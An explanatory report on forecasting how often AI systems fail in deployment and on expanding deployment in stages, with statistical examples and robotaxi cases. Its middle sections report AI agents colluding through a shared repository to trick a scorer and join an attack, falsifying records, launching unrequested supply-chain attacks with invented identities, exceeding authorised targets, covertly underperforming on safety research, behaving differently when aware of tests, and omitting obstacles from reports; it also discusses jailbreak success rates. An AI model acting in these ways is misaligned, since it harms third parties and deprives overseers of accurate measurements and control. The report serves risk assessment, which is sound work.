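Adding up the risk of all queries gives about a 0.1% chance of at least one bad output in a million uses. With 1,000 clean tests, the rule of three would give an upper bound of 3,000 bad outputs over the same number of uses. The forecast can be much more precise partly because it uses more information from each query, and partly because it assumes a pattern for untested queries.

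### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues first tried to predict when models would give instructions for making 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the usual safety training wrote 100,000 queries for each substance. The main tests used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both. These tests mostly measured how likely a model was to produce one specific harmful sentence or a key word in it.

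The researchers used 100 to 1,000 queries to predict what would happen with 10,000 to 90,000, or up to 500,000 when predicting the chance of at least one bad output. For comparison, they also fitted a simpler curve, a log-normal distribution, to all the test scores instead of only the highest. The table converts the average forecast errors into factors, so a factor of 50 means a forecast was 50 times too high or too low.

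| Forecast | Average error from the ten highest scores | Average error from the simpler curve |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability among the queries | Factor of 50 | Factor of 250 |
| Share of queries above a set probability | Factor of 6 to 7 | Factor of 2,000 to 11,000 |
| Chance of at least one bad output, from 1,000 test queries | Factor of 20 | Factor of 320 |

Forecasts of the highest probability were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. If the average error covers the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. Many of these misses were for tiny probabilities, and the average absolute error was below 2 percentage points. Even so, an error of a factor of 20 would be too large for a developer that needs to know whether it will have 20 serious failures or 400. The forecasts underestimated the probability 34%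 of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler curve, so they erred on the safe side more often.

A smaller experiment came closer to real use. Jones and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Haiku to generate 100 or 500 responses to each query, then checked them for the key word. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the riskiest query would succeed more than half the time.

The researchers also tested for power-seeking, resisting shutdown, and copying the model's weights or other important information elsewhere. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 100,000 system prompts, the instructions that prepare a model for a particular job, and answer multiple-choice questions under them. The forecast of the highest probability of a misaligned answer was off by 5 percentage points on average, and by 14 points in the cases that matter most, where no prompt in the test set had made the misaligned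 answer the more likely one. They caution that a model's multiple-choice answers may not reflect what it does in more open-ended situations.

A forecast based on only ten scores can also change considerably with a different sample of queries, and the sample may be too small to reveal the pattern at the extreme. The researchers assumed that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution, but real attackers adapt to the model. Their largest deployments were at most about a thousand times the size of the test. They expect the method to extend to billions of queries, but forecasting a billion uses from 1,000 tests would be a millionfold extrapolation, which leaves much more room for the pattern to change.

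### A type of failure missing from the tests

Suppose one query in 100,000 belongs to a rare type that makes a model fail half the time, such as requests in an unusual format. A developer tests 1,000 queries and then expects a million uses. The chance that the tests include none of the rare type is

(1 − 1/100,000)^1,000 = 99%

The chance that deployment includes at least one is

1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^1,000,000 = 99.995%

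On average, there will be 10 of these queries and 5 failures. The forecast in the invented example put the chance of a single bad output at only 0.1%, because the ten highest scores all came from ordinary queries. The rule of three still holds, since 5 failures are well below its ceiling of 3,000. That ceiling is much less useful for planning, but it doesn't depend on how risk is distributed among the queries.

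*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) separates the error in Jones and colleagues' forecast into several parts. One is random noise, which tends to make the forecast too high when it uses the ten highest scores. Another comes from the shape of the curve, because risk may rise faster or slower than the forecast's straight line. A third comes from a missing type of query and always makes the forecast too low. If the scores of ordinary queries carry little information about the missing type, no forecasting method that uses only ordinary queries can correct this third error.

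They also found forecasts that were too low on real prompts. Using messages marked as toxic from WildChat, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT, they predicted the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, chosen because the error was large, it was about 60 times too low. An offensive first word is a mild failure, but it is worrying that every forecast was too low, since Jones and colleagues' forecasts had more often been too high.

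### Training a model to fail more predictably

Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model to make the forecast more accurate. They repeatedly split a large set of queries into a small test set and a larger simulated deployment. They use the test set to forecast the highest scores in the deployment, measure the error, and adjust the model to reduce it. Their main method also blocks the part of each adjustment that would raise a query's risk, because otherwise a model could become more predictable by becoming more dangerous.

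In one experiment, a small language model had to keep a password secret. Only 0.32% of the prompts were specially optimised attacks, so a test set of 44 prompts usually contained none, while a deployment set of 891 usually contained at least one. Training reduced the squared forecast error on new passwords about 60-fold, so a typical error was roughly eight times smaller. Ordinary safety training and a statistical correction of the forecast each reduced the squared error less than sixfold.

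The training also cut the highest chance of a leak by about 40 orders of magnitude, as did ordinary safety training. The model will then practically never leak the password on these prompts, so an accurate forecast hardly matters for them. A version of the training that changes the model as little as possible is therefore a better test of whether training can improve the forecast itself. It reduced the squared error by a factor of 4.4 in a harder version of the password game and 3.2 on the toxic prompts. These improvements are useful, but a typical error on the toxic prompts was still more than half its original size.

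In a navigation task where an agent had to avoid traps on a grid, the main method reduced the forecast's squared error 14-fold, while training the agent only to perform better reduced it 15-fold. The main method did better only after the researchers also applied a statistical correction to both forecasts.

Training against any score can teach a model to lower the score without becoming safer. The password score covered only the first token, or piece of text, in a reply, so the model might have learned to leak the password later in the reply. Schwarzer and Niekum checked 8,064 longer replies from a larger version of the model. The untrained model leaked the password in 388 of them, and the trained model in none. If the replies were independent, the rule of three puts the trained model's leak rate on similar prompts below about 1 in 2,700.

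The experiments used models of at most 8 billion parameters and included only kinds of tasks that had appeared in training. The training also needs a set of queries as large as the simulated deployment. The results therefore don't show that the method would help with a type of failure nobody has thought of.

Once a developer knows about a rare type of query, it can test that type directly. If the model passes 1,000 independent tests of the type, its failure rate on that type is probably below 3 in 1,000. If one query in 100,000 is of that type, a million uses would then be expected to produce at most about 0.03 failures of that type. By comparison, after 1,000 clean tests of ordinary queries, the expected number of failures of all types could still be as high as 3,000. A deliberate search for failures can reveal new types to test. But as Jones and colleagues point out, it can also find failures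 too rare to occur in practice and miss others that will occur.

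## Why failure rates may not stay the same

Even a perfectly measured failure rate describes the system only as it was during the test. A developer who applies that rate to a larger deployment is making the unchanged-rate assumption. For the invented assistant, the assumption only has to hold roughly, because at ten times the use its failure rate could double before harm exceeded the limit of $2 million a month.

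The assumption combines seven premises:

1. Users and tasks stay alike.
2. Failures are independent.
3. Attackers do not adapt.
4. A more capable model is no more prone to harmful acts.
5. Behaviour under test matches behaviour in use.
6. Longer tasks do not add risk.
7. Human review keeps pace.

An improvement in one respect can offset a deterioration in another, so the premises don't all have to be exactly true. But errors in the same direction multiply. If three of the premises are each wrong by 30%, the failure rate rises by a factor of 1.3^3, or about 2.2, which exceeds the assistant's margin.

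### Users and tasks stay alike

A failure rate is an average over many types of task, so it can rise even if the system gets no worse at any of them. Suppose that 99% of the assistant's tasks are routine, with 1 serious failure per million, and 1% are complicated, with 101 per million. The average is 2 per million. If new users raise the share of complicated tasks to 5%, the average becomes 6 per million, and at 100 million tasks a month the harm is $3 million. The average could also fall, for example if the first customers were enthusiasts who gave the assistant its hardest work.

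The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measured how much the wording of a task can affect a model's behaviour. For *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026), researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra simulated hacking exercises with a stated target. In the ten scenarios that had provoked the most misbehaviour in early tests, Astra acted against targets outside the exercise in 26 of 50 runs. After the researchers added one sentence, "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope", it did so in 4 of 49.

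The failure rate fell from 52% to 8% when the wording changed. With so few runs, the true rate after the change could be anywhere from about 2% to 20%, but chance is very unlikely to explain the whole difference. Ordinary customers probably differ at least as much in how carefully they write instructions, so a change in who uses an agent could alter its failure rate several-fold. However, the experiment only tested wording and did not track how a product's customers changed as it grew.

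OpenAI has a method that partly addresses uncertainty about failure rates when one model replaces another. Before release, it replays past conversations with the new model, without identifying the users, to estimate how often the model will misbehave. AI Brief's *OpenAI details deployment simulation for model-risk forecasting* (2026) reports that this improved OpenAI's risk estimates across several GPT-5 models and revealed one kind of misbehaviour, "calculator hacking", before release. Replaying real conversations is a better guide to ordinary use than writing artificial test prompts. But the method assumes that future users will make roughly the same requests as past users, which is hard to defend when the developer is about to add a payment tool. Ziosi and colleagues consider methods for anticipating misuse especially immature for systems whose abilities depend on prompting and connected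 tools.

Schwarzer and Niekum found forecasting errors even when they drew the test prompts and the simulated deployment from the same collection. Any error from a change in users would add to these.

### Failures are independent

Copies of an AI model share the same weights and often the same infrastructure, so a problem that affects one copy can affect many at once. Such shared failures alone would make bad months worse without changing the long-run average failure rate. Two incidents show that running many copies together can also make each copy more likely to fail.

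In December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and put many traffic lights out of action. Waymo's robotaxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request a confirmation check before proceeding. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. However, so many cars requested checks at once that a backlog formed, and the waiting cars added to the congestion. Waymo eventually paused the service, told its cars to pull over and returned them to their depots in waves.

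A single car at a dark traffic signal would presumably have received a prompt answer to its request. The delays came from the number of cars sending requests, so a failure rate that Waymo had measured with a smaller fleet, or in a smaller outage, would have been too low. Waymo did not publish how many cars got stuck, so the failure rate can't be calculated from the 7,000 successful crossings alone. Philip Koopman, an autonomous-vehicle expert at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in a report carried by LexisNexis that if a company mishandles a blackout, regulators should demand proof that it can handle an earthquake.

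The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 involved agents that influenced one another. METR, an evaluation organisation, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, sent three investigators to OpenAI. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks, and intended to keep them fully isolated from one another. But all of them could install software from the same internal repository, which let some agents notice the others.

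The agents used the repository as a message board. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files over several days, and about 700 joined the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in ExploitGym, and they were looking for a way to trick the automated scorer. One agent became a coordinator, and 9 of 30 randomly sampled agents had received work that originated with it. Some agents risked their own scores by running experiments to get information for the group.

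METR concludes that the agents reached milestones none could have reached alone. A developer who tested one agent at a time would have missed a failure that required hundreds of agents. The number of possible pairs also grows much faster than the number of agents. Ten agents form 45 pairs, and 1,200 form about 719,000. Nobody has shown that risk grows in proportion to the number of pairs, but if contact between agents causes failures, the rate per agent could rise as the developer runs more agents.

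The incident does not mean that agents always act together. If OpenAI launched at least 20,000 agents, at most 6% found the board. The agents also depended on one shared repository, and closing that channel should restore much of the isolation. Shared software also lets a developer repair every copy at once. After the blackout, Waymo began sending all of its cars an update that alerts them to power cuts in the area.

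### Attackers do not adapt

A model's failure rate may change because people who want its help with a crime look for gaps in its safeguards. OpenAI says its tests of GPT-6 Astra included jailbreaks (techniques for getting past a model's safeguards) that had worked in earlier testing periods. Those tests can show that old attacks no longer work. OpenAI also tested the model against its newest automated attackers, which better imitate people who adapt their methods.

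Persistence matters even if attackers learn nothing. The first row of this table recalls how often requests got past each model's own refusals in OpenAI's jailbreak tests. The other rows give an attacker's overall chance if every attempt had that same independent chance of success:

| Attempts | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 8.5% |
| 10 | 99.5% | 59% |
| 50 | Almost 100% | 99% |

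Astra is nearly five times safer against someone who tries once, but only 1.7 times safer against someone who tries ten times. These figures assume that attempts are independent, which real attempts rarely are. They probably overstate an attacker's chances if the attacker repeats the same request, but they understate them if the attacker learns from each refusal. Neither column accounts for OpenAI's other defences.

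Safeguards have improved a great deal. The UK Department for Science, Innovation & Technology reported in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* that the institute's testers once needed minutes to find a universal jailbreak, one that works on a wide range of requests, but needed several hours for a later generation of models, roughly 40 times as long. They still found a way past the safeguards of every system they tested.

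A larger audience can offset some of that gain, because attackers can share what they find. Suppose finding a jailbreak used to take ten minutes and now takes 6 hours and 40 minutes. If ten times as many people are searching, the first jailbreak will take only about four times as long to find as before. Once someone publishes it, the others can use it without searching. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, so the search may also need less human effort than the 40-fold figure suggests.

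Safeguards can also get weaker from one model to the next. The newsletter writer thezvi reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI found resistance to jailbreaks had declined in GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, and adjusted which high-risk requests the models refuse. A developer therefore can't apply an older model's result to its successor.

### A more capable model is no more prone to harmful acts

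In the full version of AISI's simulated test, GPT-6 Astra carried out attacks nobody had requested far more often than its predecessors. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports these attacks in 29.2% of runs for Astra, 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5, which AISI tested on fewer scenarios. A supply-chain attack targets software that the intended victim relies on. Here, the model usually tried to insert malicious code into an open-source program, sometimes after inventing a false identity to deceive the program's maintainers.

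AISI created conditions in which this might happen. A language model, given guidance on what tends to provoke such behaviour, wrote 100 scenarios. Most began partway through a hacking exercise, with a summary of earlier attempts that had all failed. Internet access appeared to be on by accident. Another model, usually Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, simulated the results of every action, so no real system was at risk. AISI ran each scenario five times, for up to 200 turns, and switched off the classifiers that OpenAI uses to block cyberattacks.

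The 29.2% is therefore not an estimate of how often Astra attacks people in ordinary use. The comparison between models is more informative, although it partly reflects differences in ability. Souly and colleagues found that many runs ended because the model could not create an account on the simulated website. A more capable model will get past such obstacles more often, even if it is no more willing to attack. It makes little difference to the victim whether ability or willingness explains the higher rate.

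Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* cites a contrasting result from OpenAI's own testing, in which Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and Astra never did. In another set of AISI tests, reported by The Decoder, five models from OpenAI and Anthropic all tried to cheat at hacking exercises by taking shortcuts or breaking explicit rules, and the rates of attempted cheating hardly changed as the models improved.

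| Test | Less capable model | More capable model |
|---|---|---|
| AISI: completed an unrequested supply-chain attack | GPT-5.6 Sol: 6.3% | GPT-6 Astra: 29.2% |
| OpenAI: went beyond the authorised target | GPT-5.6 Sol: 48% | GPT-6 Astra: 0% |
| AISI: tried to cheat at hacking exercises | GPT-5.4: 14.1% | GPT-5.6 Sol: 12.6% |
| AISI: tried to cheat at hacking exercises | Claude Opus 4.7: 9.1% | Claude Mythos Preview: 7.8% |

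The GPT-5.4 figure comes from 67 cases in 475 runs. If AISI ran the other models about as often, chance could easily explain the small differences in the last two rows, but the first two rows need another explanation. Astra may respect clear boundaries better than Sol but overstep unclear ones more often, and the large effect of AISI's added sentence fits that idea. OpenAI could also have trained Astra against the types of failure in its own tests, whereas AISI built its scenarios from recent incidents. If so, a developer should expect its failure rate to fall for problems it already knows about, but should be much less confident that the rate will fall for other problems.

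The evidence from later models is inconclusive. GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI withheld, was more deceptive than its predecessors in internal tests and used outside tools and services without permission, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*. GPT-6.2 Astra performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most of OpenAI's tests, but more often left known obstacles out of its reports, thezvi writes. OpenAI's decision to withhold one of the three models modestly supports the premise for released models, because screening out the worst models keeps the failure rate in actual use below the rate among all the models a developer trains.

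A model can also attempt harm less often than another and still do more of it, if more of its attempts succeed. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that AISI tested three models on a simulated company network with strong defences. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the network in every completed run, and Sol failed every time. The network had no human defenders, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. If Sol attempted such an attack in 2% of tasks and always failed, and an Astra model attempted it in 1% and always succeeded, replacing Sol with the Astra model would halve the attempts but raise the rate of harmful failures from zero to 1%.

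### Behaviour under test matches behaviour in use

Some language models recognise that they are being tested, which may change how they behave. In one OpenAI training run, this evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6%.

Suppose that a model never fails when it recognises a test, that it recognises a share *a* of its tests, and that recognition has nothing to do with how risky the task is. Its failure rate in real use is then

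measured rate ÷ (1 − *a*)

When *a* is 2%, the true rate is 1.02 times the measured rate. At 20.6% it is 1.26 times the measured rate, and at 50% it is double, which would use up the invented assistant's margin. The correction could be far larger if the model mostly recognises the tests that matter. A test that offers an obvious chance to cause serious harm may be easier to recognise than a request to tidy a spreadsheet.

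Evaluation awareness is also hard to measure. In its system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI (2026) explains that it measures a model's reasoning about grading and monitoring only when the model writes that reasoning down, so the figures would miss a model that recognises a test without mentioning it. Transformer describes Astra as remarkably aware of being evaluated and reports a concern that it may be pretending to behave well to pass. OpenAI found more signs of awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra.

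Awareness of being tested could also make a model look worse than it is. Astra may have attacked more freely in AISI's simulation than it would in reality if it thought nobody could get hurt, and Souly and colleagues think this could explain some of its behaviour. In its written reasoning, Astra sometimes treated the people it was deceiving as real and sometimes pointed out errors in the simulation. A developer therefore has reason to distrust the measured failure rate, but can't tell from awareness alone whether to adjust it up or down.

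Something similar had already happened outside a simulation, when AISI compared seven models on two practice networks over 122 runs. Some of the agents took unrequested actions against real people and organisations. Most of the incidents involved Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, and a few involved GPT-5.6 Sol. The programmer Simon Willison points out that AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' classifiers. The incidents make it harder to dismiss the results for Astra as a product of the simulation, though the agents were still taking a test.

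A model's behaviour may also depend on what a task appears to be for. OpenAI compared matched coding tasks and found that Astra completed about 10% of the items on a hidden checklist when the task looked like safety research, and about 16% when it looked like capabilities work. Sol showed no such gap. According to thezvi's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, Astra usually gave no obvious sign that it was holding back, and OpenAI's monitors did not flag it. Marcus Williams, whom thezvi quotes, sees no evidence of a strategy and suggests that the model may find such tasks suspicious but not want to refuse openly. Whatever the cause, a safety test that looks like safety research might not measure ordinary behaviour.

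Replaying past conversations reduces the problem, because real requests look less like tests. AI Brief reports that models were less likely to recognise OpenAI's simulated deployments as evaluations.

### Longer tasks do not add risk

As agents improve, people give them longer tasks. The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple model of how this affects success in his 2025 essay *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* It assumes a constant hazard, meaning that an agent is equally likely to fail in each minute of work, however long it has already been working. Task length means the time a skilled person would need. If an agent completes half of all tasks of length *h*, its chance of completing a task of length *t* is

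2^(−*t*/*h*)

An agent with a half-life of two hours has a 71% chance of completing a one-hour task, a 25% chance for a four-hour task and a 6% chance for an eight-hour task. It would succeed 99% of the time only on tasks of less than two minutes.

The same reasoning applies to rare, harmful failures. Suppose the invented assistant's tasks take five minutes on average, with 2 serious failures per million tasks. If users start giving it two-hour tasks, which are 24 times as long, and the hazard is constant, it will have 48 serious failures per million tasks. The rate per hour of work stays at 24 per million hours. Total harm does not change if each long task replaces 24 short ones, but it rises 24-fold if users assign as many tasks as before and every task takes two hours. Whether the failure rate stays the same therefore depends on whether the acceptance criterion measures it per task or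 per hour.

One objection to Ord's model is that agents can notice and undo their mistakes, which would make risk grow more slowly than task length. Ord noted that people's success rates fall more slowly with task length than they would under a constant hazard rate, possibly because people correct their own errors. Another objection is that the model describes failures to finish a task, most of which harm nobody, so its half-lives are weak evidence of how often an agent does something dangerous.

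For dangerous behaviour, the hazard may even increase with time. Many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face had impossible tasks, and AISI's scenarios began after a series of failed attempts. In both cases, the agents turned to prohibited methods when legitimate ones weren't working. Neither METR nor AISI ran a controlled comparison of short and long tasks, but AISI thought that longer runs might have produced more complete attacks. URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, an automated summary of METR's findings, says that cheating occurred in at least 16% of successful runs on tasks of eight hours or more. Without a comparable figure for short tasks, this doesn't show that long tasks are worse.

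Better models can offset some of the added time by working faster. On AISI's simulated company network, the median successful run took 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra and 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra. If the hazard per hour of running time stayed constant, the shorter run would cut the risk per task by about 64%.

### Human review keeps pace

Many safeguards depend on a person checking what an AI system has done, and an expansion can give that person more to check. Software offers some encouraging evidence. When code output doubled in a study by He and colleagues (2026), the merge rate (the share of proposed changes that a project accepts) stayed flat, and so did the revert rate (the share that somebody later undoes). If overwhelmed reviewers had started approving bad code, the revert rate should eventually have risen.

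This supports the premise for one well-organised kind of review at twice the volume, but doesn't show what would happen at ten times. Reverts also reflect only the mistakes somebody notices, so hurried reviewers could miss serious flaws without affecting either figure.

Waymo's backlog shows how a review process can work well until a fleet outgrows it. The company had introduced its confirmation checks as a precaution early in its deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages. Suppose a control room can answer 600 requests an hour and normally receives 200. It can handle a small outage that doubles the requests to 400. If the fleet triples but the control room's capacity stays the same, normal demand rises to 600 an hour, and the same small outage doubles it to 1,200. The queue then grows by 600 requests every hour. The higher load causes this backlog without any change in the cars'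 judgement, much as the steam dryers at Quad Cities failed because the flow around them had increased.

Investigating the Hugging Face attack also took more reading than a few people could do. METR's team spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts, each extremely long. The investigators used around $400,000 worth of AI model access and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents they describe as often unreliable. In about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, the agents had falsified records, although only on a small scale.

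More careful models can add to reviewers' work. In AISI's ten most provocative scenarios, Astra asked for permission to take a specific action in 82% of runs, whereas Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked. With nobody there to answer, Astra received an automated message telling it to use its best judgement, which it treated as permission in 44% of runs. Asking before acting makes an agent safer only if a person has time to consider the request.

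### Ranking the premises

This ranking runs from the premise that the evidence damages most to the one it supports best.

1. **Failures are independent.** Both incidents happened in real systems, and both involved failures that a test of one car or one agent would have missed.
2. **Users and tasks stay alike.** A single sentence changed Astra's rate of misbehaviour more than sixfold. What's missing is a record of how the mix of tasks changes as a product grows.
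3. **Attackers do not adapt.** This is plainly false, but defences improve too, so the failure rate may still fall. The 40-fold gain is evidence that they sometimes improve quickly.
4. **Behaviour under test matches behaviour in use.** Researchers have good evidence that models recognise tests. They know much less about how far, or in which direction, this distorts the measured failure rate.
5. **A more capable model is no more prone to harmful acts.** The rate rose, fell or stayed flat depending on the test, so a developer should measure each new model and not rely on a general trend.
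6. **Longer tasks do not add risk.** The premise is doubtful for risk per task and more plausible for risk per hour, but there is little direct evidence about harmful failures.
7. **Human review keeps pace.** This premise has a direct measurement in its favour, at least for software and ordinary workloads. Waymo's experience suggests that it is weakest when many requests arrive together.

A developer who can run only one extra test before an expansion should probably test many copies of the system at once, under conditions that strain all the copies and the people supervising them.

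## Expanding deployment in stages

A developer who can't tell in advance whether failure rates will hold can expand the deployment in steps and check after each one. *Staged expansion* has four parts: a cap on exposure at each stage, a measured outcome, a test, set beforehand, for moving to the next stage, and a person or body with the power to stop. An expansion without the preset test is only a slow launch, and the wider release of dots looks closer to that, since Altman attributed it to more efficient models rather than to safety test results.

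For the hypothetical assistant, a first stage might be 1 million tasks, and the developer would expand deployment only if there were 4 or fewer serious failures. The developer has to set this limit before the stage begins, because a developer who sees 6 failures and has no preset limit can usually find a reason not to count two of them.

### How large the next stage may be

The rule of three gives a simple way to size a stage. It puts the failure rate after *N* clean uses below about 3/*N*, so a next stage of *M* uses would have at most 3*M*/*N* expected failures. If the developer can tolerate *H* failures, the largest acceptable stage is

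*M* = *H* × *N* / 3

After 1 million uses without a failure, and with a tolerance of 30 failures, the next stage may have 10 million uses. If that stage also gives the assistant tools that make each failure four times as harmful, the same tolerance for harm allows only 7.5 failures, which limits the stage to 2.5 million uses. These figures are illustrative, and no regulator applies them as a rule.

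Few systems run for long without a serious failure. The assistant's true rate is 2 serious failures per million tasks, so it has a 14% chance of completing its first million without one. A developer who has seen some failures can replace the 3 in the formula with a larger number, such as 6.3 after two failures or 19.4 after twelve. The next table uses the pooled evidence from all stages so far, on the assumption that failures occur about as often as expected.

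| Invented stage | Tasks in this stage | Failures in this stage | Upper bound on the rate, per million | Largest next stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 million | 2 | 6.3 | 4.8 million |
| 2 | 4.8 million | 10 | 3.4 | 8.9 million |
| 3 | 8.9 million | 18 | 2.8 | 10.8 million |

The stages grow more and more slowly. With a true rate of 2 failures per million tasks and a tolerance of 30 failures per stage, a stage should not exceed 15 million tasks, however much evidence the developer gathers. To run larger stages, the developer must either make the assistant safer or tolerate more failures, and raising the tolerance should be a separate decision.

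The bound also limits only the expected number of failures. A stage with 30 expected failures has about a 5% chance of producing 40 or more, even if failures are independent.

### Confidence from past safe operation

Engineers have long reasoned this way about aircraft. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) contrasts the roughly 1,000 flights that might precede certification with the more than 62 million that the Airbus A320 series had made. A thousand test flights can't support a prediction about tens of millions. But a regulator initially needs confidence only that a small fleet will operate safely for, say, its first six months. If those months pass without failure, they provide evidence that a larger fleet will operate safely for the next six.

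*Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) works out when this reasoning is sound. It deals with self-driving cars, whose makers can't demonstrate the desired level of safety before extensive use. According to *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026), the 2022 paper links staged deployment to a conservative lower bound on the chance of operating without failure over a limited future period, or "confidence horizon".

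A simplified version shows how such a bound works. An assessor begins with a probability *θ* that the system has no dangerous fault, based on design reviews and other evidence from before operation. If there is a fault, the system fails at an unknown rate *q* per use. After *r* clean uses, the chance that the next *n* will also be clean is

[*θ* + (1 − *θ*)(1 − *q*)^(*r* + *n*)] / [*θ* + (1 − *θ*)(1 − *q*)^*r*]

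Nobody knows *q*, so a cautious assessor uses the value that makes this chance smallest. That value is neither very high nor very low, because a very high failure rate would probably have caused a failure already, and a very low one would probably cause none in the next stage. When the next stage is as large as all the failure-free use so far, the smallest chance is 2√*θ* / (1 + √*θ*).

| Size of the next stage, relative to clean use so far | Minimum chance of no failure, starting from *θ* = 50% | Minimum chance of no failure, starting from *θ* = 90% |
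|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 97.4% | 99.6% |
| Equal | 82.8% | 97.4% |
| Ten times | 59.6% | 92.7% |
| A hundred times | 51.6% | 90.5% |

Past operation without failures adds a lot to an assessor's confidence when the next expansion is small, but adds almost nothing to their original belief when the expansion is a hundredfold.

The calculation assumes that uses are independent, that the failure rate stays constant and that somebody notices every failure. Its weakest point is *θ*, the confidence that the system has no dangerous fault. A developer of aircraft software can base this confidence on a documented design process, but it is hard to see what would justify a value of 90% for a language model. A more realistic assessor would assume a low but non-zero failure rate, which weakens the assurance over long periods.

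Expanding in smaller steps makes a frequent fault more likely to appear early, when fewer people are exposed, but it doesn't remove the initial doubt about whether the system is safe. If there is a 10% chance that the system has a dangerous fault, the fault may still cause a failure eventually, perhaps at a stage with far more users.

Strong earlier evidence can greatly reduce the testing needed. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) estimates that a self-driving car must drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show that it causes no more deaths than human drivers, or 69 million if the assessor starts with a strong belief in its safety. The lower figure depends on that belief being justified.

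### Evidence from an earlier version

Developers rarely leave a system unchanged between stages. *Certified Control* (2021), a proposal for making self-driving cars easier to verify, argues that any change to the code invalidates the statistical evidence from miles already driven. Taken literally, this would make staged expansion almost impossible for AI products, because their developers change them every few weeks.

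*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) offers a less strict rule for a vehicle that moves to a new setting. In its numerical example, the assessor starts with 80% confidence in the vehicle's safety and 90% confidence that the new setting is no more dangerous than the old one. The 90% figure reflects the rate of adverse situations, which is 9% of scenarios in the new setting and 14% in the old.

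With 200 clean scenarios in the new setting and no record from the old one, confidence in the vehicle is 84.4%. Adding 1,000 clean scenarios from the old setting raises it to about 89.9%, and adding more from that setting barely raises it further. How much the old evidence helps depends on the assessor's starting beliefs. Further evidence from the new setting raises confidence more.

The developer of the invented assistant could use the same approach when adding a payment tool. The developer would struggle to claim 90% confidence that the assistant is no more dangerous with the tool than without it, so its record from before the change should count for little.

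### What real schemes control

Most real schemes have some of the four parts, but the preset test is often missing.

| Scheme | Cap on exposure | What decides the next step | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's robotaxi permits | Type of service and area | Regulators' judgement of an application | State regulators |
| US exemptions from vehicle standards | 2,500 vehicles a year per maker | Congress would have to raise the cap | Federal regulator |
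| FDA change plans for medical software | None on the number of patients | Tests that the maker and the FDA agree beforehand | The maker and the FDA |
| OpenAI's GPT-4o update, 2025 | A small trial, then all users | OpenAI's judgement of the trial and other tests | OpenAI |
| OpenAI's long-horizon model, 2026 | Limited use by employees | OpenAI's judgement after new tests | OpenAI |
| OpenAI's proposal for training, 2026 | None on the number of users | Approval of a written safety argument | Each senior reviewer |

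### Robotaxis in California

California's Department of Motor Vehicles issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and commercial deployment. The state's Public Utilities Commission licenses passenger services. In August 2023 the commission voted 3 to 1 to let Waymo and Cruise charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. City officials had asked for smaller steps tied to the companies' performance.

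A week later a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, and the DMV had the company halve its active fleet, to at most 50 driverless cars by day and 150 at night. On 2 October a human driver struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, saying that the cars were not safe for public use and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

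The regulators stopped the deployment within about three weeks of the accident. But they had approved a large expansion without saying which results would lead them to reverse it, and they depended on Cruise for a full account of what its car had done.

Waymo's record is the best evidence that a failure rate can hold during a large expansion. Over its first 7.1 million driverless miles, its researchers counted 0.6 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, about 80% fewer than the estimated 2.8 for human drivers. By June 2025, the company had logged 96 million miles, more than 13 times as many, in more cities and with changing software. It still reported about 80% fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

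To estimate the human crash rate, Waymo uses crash data from the areas where it operates and adjusts for where its cars drive and for minor crashes that people never report. Those adjustments are reasonable, but they depend on judgment, and the company's own staff did much of the analysis. Critics including Koopman also object that the mileage is too low to show much about deaths. Human drivers cause roughly one death per 100 million miles, so they would have caused only about one death over the same distance.

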